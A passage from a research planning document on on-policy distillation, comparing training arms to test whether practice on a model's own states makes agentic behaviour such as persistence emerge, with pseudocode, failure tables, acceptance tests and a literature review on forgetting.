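repeat N times:                               # N chosen before training
    for each task in the next batch:          # same tasks, same order
        reset the environment
        let the student act until it submits or reaches a limit
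        for each token the student wrote:
            q = student's next-token probabilities at that point
            p = teacher's next-token probabilities at that point
            arm B: loss = sum over vocabulary of p * log(p/q)
            arm C: loss = sum over vocabulary of q * log(q/p)
    update the student once, using the average loss
    discard the trajectories
```

The starting checkpoint has usually been trained on some demonstrations. Thinking Machines Lab recommends this because reverse KL can only strengthen tokens that the student sometimes produces, and demonstrations lead it to produce more of the teacher's tokens. But demonstrations also pass on the habits of whoever wrote them. Every arm should therefore go through the same demonstration training, and the researchers should measure agentic behaviour before and after it.

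A fixed number of attempts can cover many tasks once or a few tasks repeatedly. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* found that one attempt at each of many problems gave higher accuracy than several attempts at fewer problems. Thinking Machines Lab roughly matched a teacher's accuracy with 5,120 attempts at a single problem, but that teacher was a reward-trained version of the student. For an experiment on agency, many tasks are the safer choice because a single task presents few kinds of obstacle.

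The loss covers only the tokens the student wrote, not tool outputs. Otherwise, training would also teach the student to predict test results and file contents.

**Scoring.** The teacher can score each position in three ways:

| Scoring | What the teacher returns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | The probability of the token the student wrote | Noisy |
| Top-k | The probabilities of k likely tokens | Ignores all other tokens |
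| Full vocabulary | The probability of every token | Needs the most memory |

For a response of 7,168 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, full scoring produces about 1.1 billion probabilities, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. Top-16 scoring produces about 115,000. It also adds little time. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a method that needs the teacher's 16 most likely tokens took 2.5–6.8% more time per step than sampled-token scoring.

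Scoring only the sampled token takes the least compute and often works well with reverse KL. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compared this with top-k scoring for k of 1, 4, 16 and 64. Accuracy was similar except with k = 1, which was worse and unstable. Top-1 scoring always uses the student's most probable token, which a small update can change, whereas sampling draws different tokens over time in proportion to the student's probabilities.

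Reverse KL does little to strengthen a token that the student rarely writes, such as "reread" in the earlier example, even with full scoring. Zhang and colleagues show that when an update uses one sampled token, the change in that token's probability *q* is roughly proportional to its log-ratio reward times *q*(1 − *q*)². If the student gives "reread" a probability of 0.001, the change is about 125 times smaller than it would be at 0.5 with the same log-ratio, and the student samples the token only about once in a thousand tries. With full-vocabulary scoring, the token no longer has to be sampled, but the update still shrinks with the student's probability.

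Arms A, B and C should all use the same kind of scoring, preferably over the full vocabulary. With top-k scoring, forward KL needs the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL usually uses the student's, so arms B and C would differ in which tokens they score as well as in KL direction.

Researchers can also score whole actions by adding up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a tool call and giving each token the total. The first tokens of a command then get credit for the tokens that complete it, but not for what the tool returns. Scoring whole actions also makes the update noisier.

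**Trajectory length.** *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* also compares six limits on response length over 200 steps of mathematics training. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while 500 and 1,000 gave the student too little to learn from. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began at the ends of responses and spread towards their beginnings.

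Another test in the same work suggests why. The teacher finished long student responses from various points. Its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 student tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. A shorter limit makes the teacher's labels more useful, but it can remove the late states where the student has to deal with its own mistakes. It is better to choose tasks that a competent model can finish within the limit and that give the student some early chances to fail.

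Discarding the trajectories after each update keeps the data on-policy. Reusing them saves compute, but they stop matching the student's behavior as it changes. Suppose the student edits the wrong file in 30% of attempts when it generates a batch, but in only 10% by the time it trains on that batch. States that follow the mistake then appear in the batch three times as often as they would in new attempts.

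The Thinking Machines recipe uses importance sampling, which multiplies a token's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. This corrects for a change in the student's choice at that token, but not for a change in how often the student reaches the state where it makes that choice, which is the difference between arms A and B.

Thinking Machines Lab did not test how old samples can safely be, but a related experiment gives a reason for caution. It trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of the model's own responses with ordinary supervised learning, and the model became worse at following instructions. Chance variation in each batch may have moved the model away from the version that wrote the responses, so the data gradually became off-policy. One update per batch is a sensible default. Researchers who need to reuse batches should first check in a pilot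 run that reuse does not change the results.

### The cost of the Thinking Machines recipe

Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 recipe is a simple baseline for arm C. It scores only the sampled tokens, and its default batch is 64 prompts with four attempts at each. The published code has used Qwen3.5-9B models since June 2026 because the training platform retired the original ones.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base first trained on demonstrations for 400,000 mathematics prompts and reached 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reaching 70% with more demonstrations would take 9 times as much computation if the demonstrations already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher has to generate them.

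These figures depend on several conditions:

- Nobody ran the larger demonstration training. Thinking Machines Lab extended the trend from smaller runs to about 2 million prompts.
- The figures cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. If the shared first stage is included, the published numbers give ratios of about 3.5 and 4.4.
- The ratios count arithmetic operations. Measured in GPU time, the 9-fold saving would be closer to 18-fold, because the teacher can score many tokens in parallel.
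- The actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, but the calculation uses the cost of the larger Qwen3-32B.

The Qwen3 Technical Report gives AIME 2024 scores of 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. These GPU hours don't include finding or training a suitable teacher. Agentic tasks also require running tools and resetting environments, which may reduce the saving in compute.

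### Tool use over many turns

In mathematics without tools, the student's text usually moves away gradually from what the teacher would write. A tool call can change the state abruptly, because after a wrong command the transcript may contain an error message or a misleading result that the teacher would never have produced.

*SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between teacher and student for small Qwen3 students that could run Python code. In a sample of 800 trajectories, the gap grew sharply as failed tool calls accumulated. The teacher's predictions also became less certain and more variable. This is the same recovery problem that limits DAgger.

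Their remedy gives each step its own weight, where a step is everything the student writes between two tool outputs. They measure the gap at a step by averaging the absolute log-ratio over its tokens. Their formula for the weight is a product of ratios between successive gaps, but the intermediate terms cancel. Apart from a small stabilising constant, the result is:

- Weight of a step = gap at the first step / gap at this step, up to a maximum slightly above 1.

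If the gap is 0.2 at the first step and 0.8 after a failed test, the later step has a weight of 0.25. If the student recovers and the gap returns to 0.2, the weight returns to 1.

The full method also adds an outcome reward, so it would not suit arm B or C. On four tests of mathematics, science and code, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 36.3% with ordinary on-policy distillation, 40.8% with the method without its outcome reward, and 43.0% with the full method. The weighting therefore seems to help without outcome reward, although the teacher was trained with reward.

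The teacher's feedback on steps after an error still helped. With outcome reward included, ignoring every step after the first failed call gave 31.9%, compared with 34.7% when all steps had equal weight. Discarding these steps would therefore remove useful training, along with much of the practice the experiment is meant to test.

Another response is a turn-level curriculum, which starts by training on only the first turn or two and adds later turns as the student improves. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* suggests gradually extending the supervised part of a trajectory in this way. By the time the student trains on later turns, it should make fewer early mistakes and reach states where the teacher's supervision is better.

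Both methods change the mixture of states that the experiment is trying to compare. Suppose a student's attempt has four steps of equal length, two before a failed test and two after it, with gaps of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The steps get weights of 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The states after the failure make up 50% of the attempt but only 20% of the weight in training, so the student learns less from them.

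A curriculum leaves out late states at first, then draws them from a more competent student. By then the student may have stopped making some early mistakes, so it would never practise recovering from their later consequences. In either case, comparing arms A and B would show the effect of only a selected part of practice, weighted towards states where the student already agrees with the teacher.

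The main experiment should therefore weight all steps equally and include every turn from the beginning. If this makes training unstable, easier tasks or a teacher that handles the student's mistakes better would be preferable to reweighting. If reweighting is unavoidable, arm A should use the same weighting rule, and the researchers should report how much weight remains on states that follow errors.

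### What to match across the arms

A fair comparison might seem to require equal training in every arm, but "equal" can mean several things:

| Quantity matched | What the comparison shows | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The effect of the same number of training steps | Tokens, compute and task score |
| Tokens in the loss | The effect of training on the same amount of text | Updates, if response lengths differ |
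| Compute | What each method achieves on the same budget | Updates and tokens |
| Task score | How agentic equally successful models are | How much training each needed |
| KL from the start | How agentic models are after changing equally far | What changed, and task score |

KL from the start measures how far a student's probabilities have moved from their original values. Arms are easiest to compare when researchers average this KL over the same states for all of them. If they measured each student on its own trajectories, differences between the states would also affect the result.

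These quantities cannot all be equal because the methods learn at different speeds and use different amounts of resources. Once the batch size and learning rate are fixed, the main remaining choice is when to stop training, and a single stopping point cannot satisfy all five conditions.

An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab shows how much matching the two methods on training steps can conflict with matching them on score. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model. The distilled student reached the same score in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Stopping both methods after 10 steps would leave the reinforcement-learning model far behind, while stopping them at the same score would give it at least seven times as many updates.

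Comparing equally capable models by matching them on task score may not solve this, because the score is itself a result of training and can depend on the behaviour under study. Persistent models solve more tasks, so selecting models with equal scores also affects how persistent the selected models are.

Suppose a model's score is the sum of its skill and its persistence, in invented units. Arm A ends with 30 points of skill and 10 of persistence, for a score of 40. Arm B ends with 30 of skill and 20 of persistence, for a score of 50, so practice has added 10 points of persistence. To match the scores, the researchers use an earlier checkpoint from arm B with 25 points of skill and 15 of persistence. Matching has reduced the measured effect of practice on persistence from 10 points to 5.

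Matching can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose instead that arm B ends with 40 points of skill and 10 of persistence, so practice has improved only skill. An earlier checkpoint of arm B with a score of 40 might have 32 points of skill and 8 of persistence. Arm B would then look less persistent than arm A, although both arms end training equally persistent. Matching on KL from the starting model can mislead in the same way, because that KL is also a result of training.

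The main comparison should use a number of updates chosen in advance, with the same batch size and length limit in every arm. This also roughly matches the number of tokens if the students write trajectories of similar length. Arm E will probably need a longer run as well. The researchers can save checkpoints throughout and plot agentic behaviour against updates, task score and KL divergence from the starting model. The choice of what to match matters little if the arms rank in the same order on every plot. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on which question the researchers are asking.

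### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Visible signs | Possible fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible teacher | The two models favour different tokens from the start, and the student improves little | Demonstrations from the teacher before distillation, or a closer teacher |
| Teacher with nothing new | Small loss and weak updates from the start, with no gain in score | A teacher with a skill the student lacks |
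| Entropy collapse | Attempts at the same task become nearly identical | More varied prompts, or forward KL |
| Length inflation | Repetition, unfinished tasks and responses that reach the limit | Matching end tokens, or clipping extreme scores |
| Noisy teacher scores | Scores bear little relation to the quality of the attempt | Shorter tasks, or a teacher closer to the student |

A strong teacher can still be incompatible with the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* measures compatibility by how much the teacher's 16 most likely next tokens overlap with the student's, in states the student reaches. This overlap rose from about 72% to over 91% during training with one successful teacher, but hardly changed in a failed run. One fix was to train the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses first, which raised the overlap at the start of distillation and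 the accuracy at the end.

If the experiment uses this fix, every arm should start from the resulting checkpoint. If only arm B received the extra demonstrations, its results would mix the effect of copying with the effect of practice.

**A teacher with nothing new** to teach can be harder to notice, because a small loss looks like success. A 1.5-billion-parameter student started with a much smaller loss against a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family than against a reward-trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The student learned almost nothing from the 7-billion-parameter teacher but closed more than 80% of the gap to the reward-trained one.

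In these experiments, the teachers that had something new to teach had learned it through reinforcement learning. Using such a teacher would bring outcome reward into the arm through the teacher's own training. To test practice alone, it is better to give the teacher extra supervised training on human demonstrations of a skill the student lacks, such as using an unfamiliar tool.

**Entropy collapse** can accompany rising accuracy. Zhang and colleagues distilled a larger teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student that had already been trained on demonstrations. The student's average accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct fell from 71.5% to 67.2%. If a student's attempts all follow the same approach, there are fewer chances to observe it working around an obstacle.

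Prompts can contribute to this. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that prompts from the teacher's training improved accuracy but greatly reduced the student's entropy, and recommends adding other prompts. The gap between the student's and teacher's entropies in the same states is a better warning sign than the student's entropy alone, because a student with low entropy has copied the teacher correctly if the teacher is equally certain.

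Length inflation can occur when the student and teacher use different tokens to end a response, as happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Training made the student's end token less likely, but the student almost never sampled the teacher's end token and so did not learn to use it. Responses became longer and more repetitive. Using the same end token for both models removed the problem, as did leaving end tokens out of the loss.

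Such a token can also disrupt learning at other positions because all positions share the same parameters. With another teacher, the log-ratio for the student's end token was −22.5, so the teacher's probability was about 6 billion times lower than the student's. In a sample of 200 positions, this one token accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on each other.

Throughout this run, the student and teacher still agreed closely about the next token, which Zhang and colleagues call spurious agreement. When the teacher continued a student response that had begun to repeat itself, the teacher became more likely to repeat itself too. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the student has learned well.

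*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* gives another explanation for changes in response length. If the update averages scores over a response, extra filler reduces the average penalty for earlier mistakes. Some students in its experiments instead learned to stop after a safe introduction that the teacher scored well. Capping extreme log-ratios reduced these problems and, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, raised average accuracy on seven tests from 26.7% to 28.1%. Another method, which shrinks large log-ratios without capping them, worked better with a smaller teacher but hardly helped with this one. Both methods change the loss, so if either is used, arms C and D should use the same one.

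**Noisy scores** become more common when the teacher is much larger than the student. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked at the tokens that state the final answer to a mathematics problem and called a score noisy if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. The noise rate was 30.6% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The larger teacher gave about 97% of answers a negative score, whether they were right or wrong.

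This noise did not necessarily stop the student from improving. Training only on trajectories with noisy answer scores gave about the same accuracy as training only on the others. One reason may be that the answer tokens are a tiny part of each trajectory.

A broader check, though not a reliable way to identify good teachers, is to subtract the average log-ratio on failed attempts from the average on successful ones. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, this difference was negative for a poorly matched teacher and rose above zero for the most successful one. But in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a successful attempt had a higher average score than a failed one about 73% of the time with the teacher that worked and 75% with the teacher that failed.

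For arms B and C, the teacher's scores should show how the teacher would continue from the student's state, but they do not have to identify successful attempts.

### Acceptance tests

A null result on agency is informative only if the arm passes these tests. The researchers should set the thresholds before training and should not use the tests to pick a favourable checkpoint.

1. **The student has moved towards the teacher in new states.** The researchers should let the student attempt unseen tasks and compare its probabilities with the teacher's before and after training. They should also do this on a fixed set of states, since the average gap could shrink just because the student visits easier ones. States after errors need a separate result. The training signal cannot replace this test: Zhang and colleagues found that sampled tokens moved in the direction of their own scores only about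 half the time, because updates at other positions interfered.

2. **The student has learned the task.** Its score on unseen tasks should rise by a meaningful share of the original gap to the teacher. If the score has not changed, the student may have learned too little for practice to affect anything.

3. **The student still behaves normally.** It should finish most tasks within the limit, without heavy repetition or a sudden change in response length. Someone should also read a random sample of trajectories.

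4. **The student has practised the relevant situations.** The training trajectories should contain enough failed tests, blocked permissions or other obstacles of the kind that the agency test uses. A student that never met a blocked permission has not practised dealing with one.

5. **The teacher can help from the student's mistakes.** The researchers can stop the student after an error and let the teacher finish the task, then compare its success rate with the student's from the same point. They should repeat this at early and late turns. If the teacher does no better, its labels probably contain little useful advice about recovery.

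6. **The teacher makes a difference.** Ding and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own mathematics responses with no teacher, by giving a fixed weight of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens that the student had considered least likely. Accuracy rose about as much as it did with on-policy distillation. A refined version gave larger penalties where the student was less certain. It averaged 35.8% on three competitions, compared with 22.2% for distillation, and made the student write longer responses with more words such as "wait" and "but". An agency test might count this as persistence.

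Much of that gain may have come from recovering a skill the model already had. Before training, it scored 46.6% on AIME 2024 with its built-in reasoning mode on, close to the 48.9% it reached after the refined training with that mode off. Even so, arm C needs a no-teacher control of this kind. If the control matches arm C in task score and in closeness to the teacher, the researchers have not shown that the student learned from the teacher's labels.

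7. **The procedure can transmit agentic behaviour.** The researchers should repeat the arm with a teacher that they have deliberately made persistent, for example through supervised training on demonstrations of repeated attempts. The student should then become more persistent on the agency test. If it does not, either the training cannot transmit the behaviour or the test cannot detect it, and a null result with the ordinary teacher would be uninformative.

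## What experiments show about training on a model's own states

Researchers have compared models trained on their own text with models trained on text from other sources, though not to study agency. Most wanted to explain why reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, or why its gains carry over better to new tasks. If training on the model's own states explains those advantages, practice becomes a more plausible explanation for agentic behaviour too. But this only follows if the models trained on their own states received no outcome reward, and several of these studies introduced one by filtering the training data by outcome.

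### What theory predicts

The original argument for DAgger rests on two worst-case bounds. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the learner errs at a rate of ε per step. The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most:

- T² × ε for a learner that copies recordings of the expert.
- About u × T × ε for DAgger, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task.

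With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the first bound is 100, which is as bad as getting every step wrong. The second is about u.

Total error can grow with the square of the task's length because one mistake can affect every later step. If a learner has a 0.01 probability of leaving the expert's path at each step and never returns, it spends an average of about 0.5 steps off the path in a 10-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore multiplies the steps off the path by about 70.

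DAgger's advantage depends on u, which is small if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the two bounds are the same. Also, ε is the error rate in the expert's states for offline training, but in the learner's own states for DAgger, where a low rate may be harder to achieve.

Foster and colleagues later showed that plain copying can avoid the quadratic growth. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem. If a student maximises the probability of n demonstrations, its distance from the teacher, measured over whole trajectories, is at most about ln(N)/n, where N is the number of policies the student could learn. With a million possible policies and 1,400 demonstrations, this limit is about 0.01. The formula does not include the length of the task. The older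 bound takes the error rate per step as given, while the newer one accounts for longer demonstrations containing more steps to learn from.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the teacher, meaning that some setting of its parameters would reproduce the teacher's behaviour. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* reports that under this condition offline imitation already matched the expert on reasoning tasks and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. This counts against the usual explanation that own-state training helps by stopping errors from building up. When the student cannot represent the teacher, the paper proves that offline imitation is limited by what the demonstrations can reveal, and it gives a condition under which own-state training still earns a high reward.

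Own-state training does not always have the advantage with such a student. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* compares how many samples each approach needs. If the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a whole trajectory stays within a bound, own-state training needs extra samples when the teacher labels each state with a single action, while training on teacher-written trajectories does not. Own-state training can be much more efficient when the teacher provides full next-token probabilities, which is another reason to use them in arm B.

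On-policy distillation often beats supervised fine-tuning even when the teacher is a reward-trained model with the student's own architecture, so a student too small to copy its teacher cannot fully explain the advantage. Sriraman and colleagues propose noise in the teacher as an explanation. In their model, the teacher takes a good action with probability 1 − η and one drawn from a noise distribution with probability η, while the student has to do as well as a noise-free teacher would.

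Offline, the number of demonstrations needed then grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T, where (1 − η)^T is the chance that a demonstration contains no noise. With 5% noise, an increase from 100 to 500 steps multiplies this number by about 800 million. If the student acts and the noisy teacher only labels its states, the number grows with the square of the length, so the same increase multiplies it by 25. The teacher's random actions still affect the labels, but they no longer determine which states come next. These results assume that the learner knows how the noise behaves. If the learner does not know this, the guarantee requires the noise-free teacher to be deterministic.

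Sriraman and colleagues tested this by having student models add 31 numbers modulo 7 and solve school mathematics problems. They made the teacher noisy by corrupting 20% of its actions in the first task and by sampling from it at a temperature of 4 in the second, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. Training on the student's own states worked substantially better than copying the teacher when the teacher was noisy, but the results were close without the noise.

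For the six-arm experiment, this theory predicts that practice will add little accuracy when the teacher is reliable and the student can represent the teacher's policy. Practice should help more if the student is too small to do so or the demonstrations contain mistakes. Sampling the teacher at a high temperature in arm A could therefore make practice look more useful than it is.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

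Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much of it occurs with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. They used a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

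Reinforcement learning differed from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. It used the model's own answers, and it made wrong answers less likely instead of only making right ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues crossed the two on the science questions:

| Source of answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |
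| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

SimPO uses a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers to train a model to prefer the correct ones. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. 1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0.

The use of the model's own answers accounted for the difference in forgetting. 1–0 Reinforce caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

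Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then measured its gain on that task and its average drop on others, including mathematics and safety tests. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested it against GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare attempts with each other.

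| Method | Average gain on the trained task | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6 points | 25.4 points |
| REINFORCE | 9.7 points | 1.5 points |
| GRPO | 24.7 points | 0.5 points |

*Averages over the two larger models and the three training tasks, calculated from the scores that Chen and colleagues published.*

REINFORCE, which does not compare attempts with each other as GRPO does, learned much less than GRPO but also forgot little, so that comparison does not explain the low forgetting. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model does not explain it either, since removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

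Chen and colleagues then tested how recent the model's own answers have to be to limit forgetting. Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers the model wrote before training began, still caused severe forgetting. Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data, matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. On-policy data can therefore be somewhat out of date and still help, but answers from the original model are not enough.

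### When a filter does the work of a reward

Neither study tested training on a model's own states without outcome reward. All four methods in *RL's Razor* select by outcome. 1–0 Reinforce discards wrong answers, and even the supervised data came from sampling DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o and keeping a correct answer. The experiment separates the effect of on-policy data from that of negative examples, but not from that of selecting by outcome.

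In 1–0 Reinforce, the filter is the only source of learning. Without it, the model would train on all of its own samples, with the tokens it wrote as the targets, and the average update would be the sum of *q* × ∇log *q*, which is zero, as in the reverse-KL derivation.

On-policy distillation needs no filter because its targets come from the teacher, so training can improve the student even if every attempt fails.

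The filter may also explain why 1–0 Reinforce forgets so little. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, the one closest to the original model in KL comes from keeping only that model's correct answers. Suppose a student fixes the date parser in half its attempts. It swaps two variables in 30% of all attempts, rewrites the function in 15% and installs a different library in 5%.

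Filtering these attempts gives a distribution of 60%, 30% and 10% over the three repairs, with a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the original student. A demonstrator who always installs the other library also passes every test, but copying this demonstrator gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.00. The filtered student still uses the successful repairs in the same proportions as before.

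Shenfeld and colleagues compared many possible predictors of forgetting and found that the best was how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. They also constructed the fixed set of correct labels that would move the classifier least. The classifier forgot less after supervised training on these labels than after reinforcement learning, even though none of the training data came from the model as it changed. Training on a model's own states is therefore one way to keep it close to its starting point, but well-chosen offline labels can do the same.

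Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. A small Llama model trained on general knowledge moved less with Self-SFT than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (39.3 against 48.4) but forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9).

*Retaining by Doing* has the same problem with outcomes. Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and Self-SFT. They do not mention a filter for Iterative-SFT, but the earlier methods they cite for it use one, and without a filter the model would have had little to learn from.

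Comparing Self-SFT with Iterative-SFT is still useful because the model writes its own answers in both. The answers differ in age, but Iterative-SFT also filters a new set in every round, which gives the model more information about outcomes. It also ran for more rounds, until its accuracy matched that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten the reasoning of models that write thousands of tokens per problem. Starting from GRPO, they removed the KL penalty and the comparison between attempts, and set the reward to 1 for a correct answer of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 otherwise. This reduces the method to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct, short answers. They describe it as "reward-free", which could easily mislead someone looking for evidence about practice. No reward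 appears in the final formula, but the filter conveys the same information.

The method shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from an average of 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while the model's accuracy on five mathematics tests rose slightly, from 59.0% to 59.9%.

To test whether on-policy data was responsible, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, with the same filter, but had it generate new answers only about once every 50 steps. Its answers became only modestly shorter, and it lost a substantial amount of accuracy. This is good evidence that recent samples matter when they are selected by outcome, but it provides little evidence about recent samples used without selection.

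They also found that the method failed when the model sampled its answers at a temperature other than 1. Lower temperatures made answers too short and sometimes caused accuracy to collapse, and training did not converge at higher temperatures. A model sampled at another temperature visits states at different rates from the policy being trained, so arm B should also sample at a temperature of 1.

### Comparisons without a correctness filter

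Two studies trained language models on their own states without selecting correct answers. In the first, from May 2026, Nie deliberately damaged a 0.6-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it too aggressively, then used it to teach a student. The student wrote the opening of each response, and the teacher wrote a short continuation for the student to learn.

| Model | School mathematics | Truthfulness | General knowledge |
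|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Damaged teacher | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |

The student scored higher than the teacher, its only source of supervision, on all three tests. Nie suggests that the teacher's supervision was still useful in individual states, although the teacher's own actions led it into bad ones. The mathematics score fits this explanation because it is higher than both the teacher's and the base model's. On the other two tests, the student scored below the base model and above the teacher, as expected of any student that had moved only part of the way towards its teacher.

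Nie did not train a student on the damaged teacher's own trajectories. Such a student might also have outperformed the teacher, in which case the source of the states would not explain why the student did better. The study used one small model, and the gain in mathematics over the base model was 1.8 points.

In the second study, from September 2026, Piskorz and colleagues made the comparison missing from Nie's by varying the source of states, KL direction and learning rate separately. Every condition used the teacher's probabilities as targets, and the loss did not select responses by correctness. The students had 1 billion parameters, and the main results average three runs per condition.

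On seven tests unrelated to the training task, average scores changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The source of the states mattered much less. When Piskorz and colleagues tried more learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's states caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison, the opposite of what the earlier studies would suggest.

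Learning rate alone cannot explain why these results differ from those in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many learning rates and compared the best models from each method. A more likely reason is that the earlier studies changed both who wrote the training text and who supplied the targets. Their supervised models learned to write another model's tokens, while their on-policy models learned to repeat some of their own. In the distillation study, the same teacher supplied the targets regardless of who wrote the text. Much of the protection against forgetting may therefore come from using a model's own tokens as targets, which on-policy distillation does not do.

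Researchers have also credited reinforcement learning with changing only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the low-precision number format used in training, which rounds very small changes to zero. When they used a more precise format, the trained model performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a small fraction of parameters. Piskorz and colleagues found that 85–90% of parameters stayed practically unchanged at the lower learning rate and 52–60% at the higher one, with little difference between the two sources of states.

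Piskorz and colleagues found the clearest benefit of own-state training on harder problems. They trained students on three-number Countdown, using text from policies that ranged from closer to the teacher to closer to the student, and then tested them on a four-number version. Accuracy on the harder version rose steadily as the text became more like the student's own, and was 10–15% higher at that end of the range with either KL direction.

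However, this early advantage did not reliably last through reinforcement learning. After 300 further steps with outcome reward on the harder version, the best results came from students that had trained on the teacher's states, even though some had started near 0%. If agentic behaviour works the same way, a difference between arms A and B might shrink or reverse once developers add outcome reward.

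Two comparisons from earlier sections are also relevant because neither uses an outcome score in the student's loss. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* found that training on the student's own states improved mathematics results by 1.8 points, and Askin and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on the transfer of misalignment.

| Study | What the on-policy model learns from | Selected by correctness? | Main limit as evidence about practice |
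|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Its own correct answers | Yes | Targets change along with the states |
| Chen and colleagues | Its own answers, renewed each pass | Almost certainly | Newer answers bring more outcome information |
| Zhao and colleagues, on shorter reasoning | Its own correct, short answers | Yes | Tests only how recent the selected answers are |
| Nie | The teacher's continuations of its text | No filter described | No offline student of the same teacher |
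| Piskorz and colleagues | The teacher's probabilities on its text | No | Small students and mostly short answers |

The experiments by Sriraman and colleagues also use imitation instead of reward, but their largest effects depend on noise the researchers added. Among the studies in the table, only Piskorz and colleagues change the source of states while holding the targets, KL direction and learning rate fixed, and they find the smallest benefit from practice.

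### How much the choice of data explains

Supervised fine-tuning may also have looked worse than it is because researchers gave it less data, or less suitable data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and evaluating it on general reasoning tasks in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on general reasoning.

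Training on answers written by the reward-trained version of the same model led to better general reasoning than training on answers from a stronger model with 14 billion parameters. A mixture of 70% answers from the reward-trained version and 30% from the stronger model was better than either alone.

The amount of data mattered more. Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, while the supervised model had seen one answer. Hou and colleagues therefore built larger supervised sets to match what reinforcement learning had used:

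| What they matched | Size of the supervised set | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than with one answer to every problem, but below reinforcement learning |
| Correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly below reinforcement learning |
| All attempts, right or wrong | About 138,000 | Comparable to reinforcement learning |

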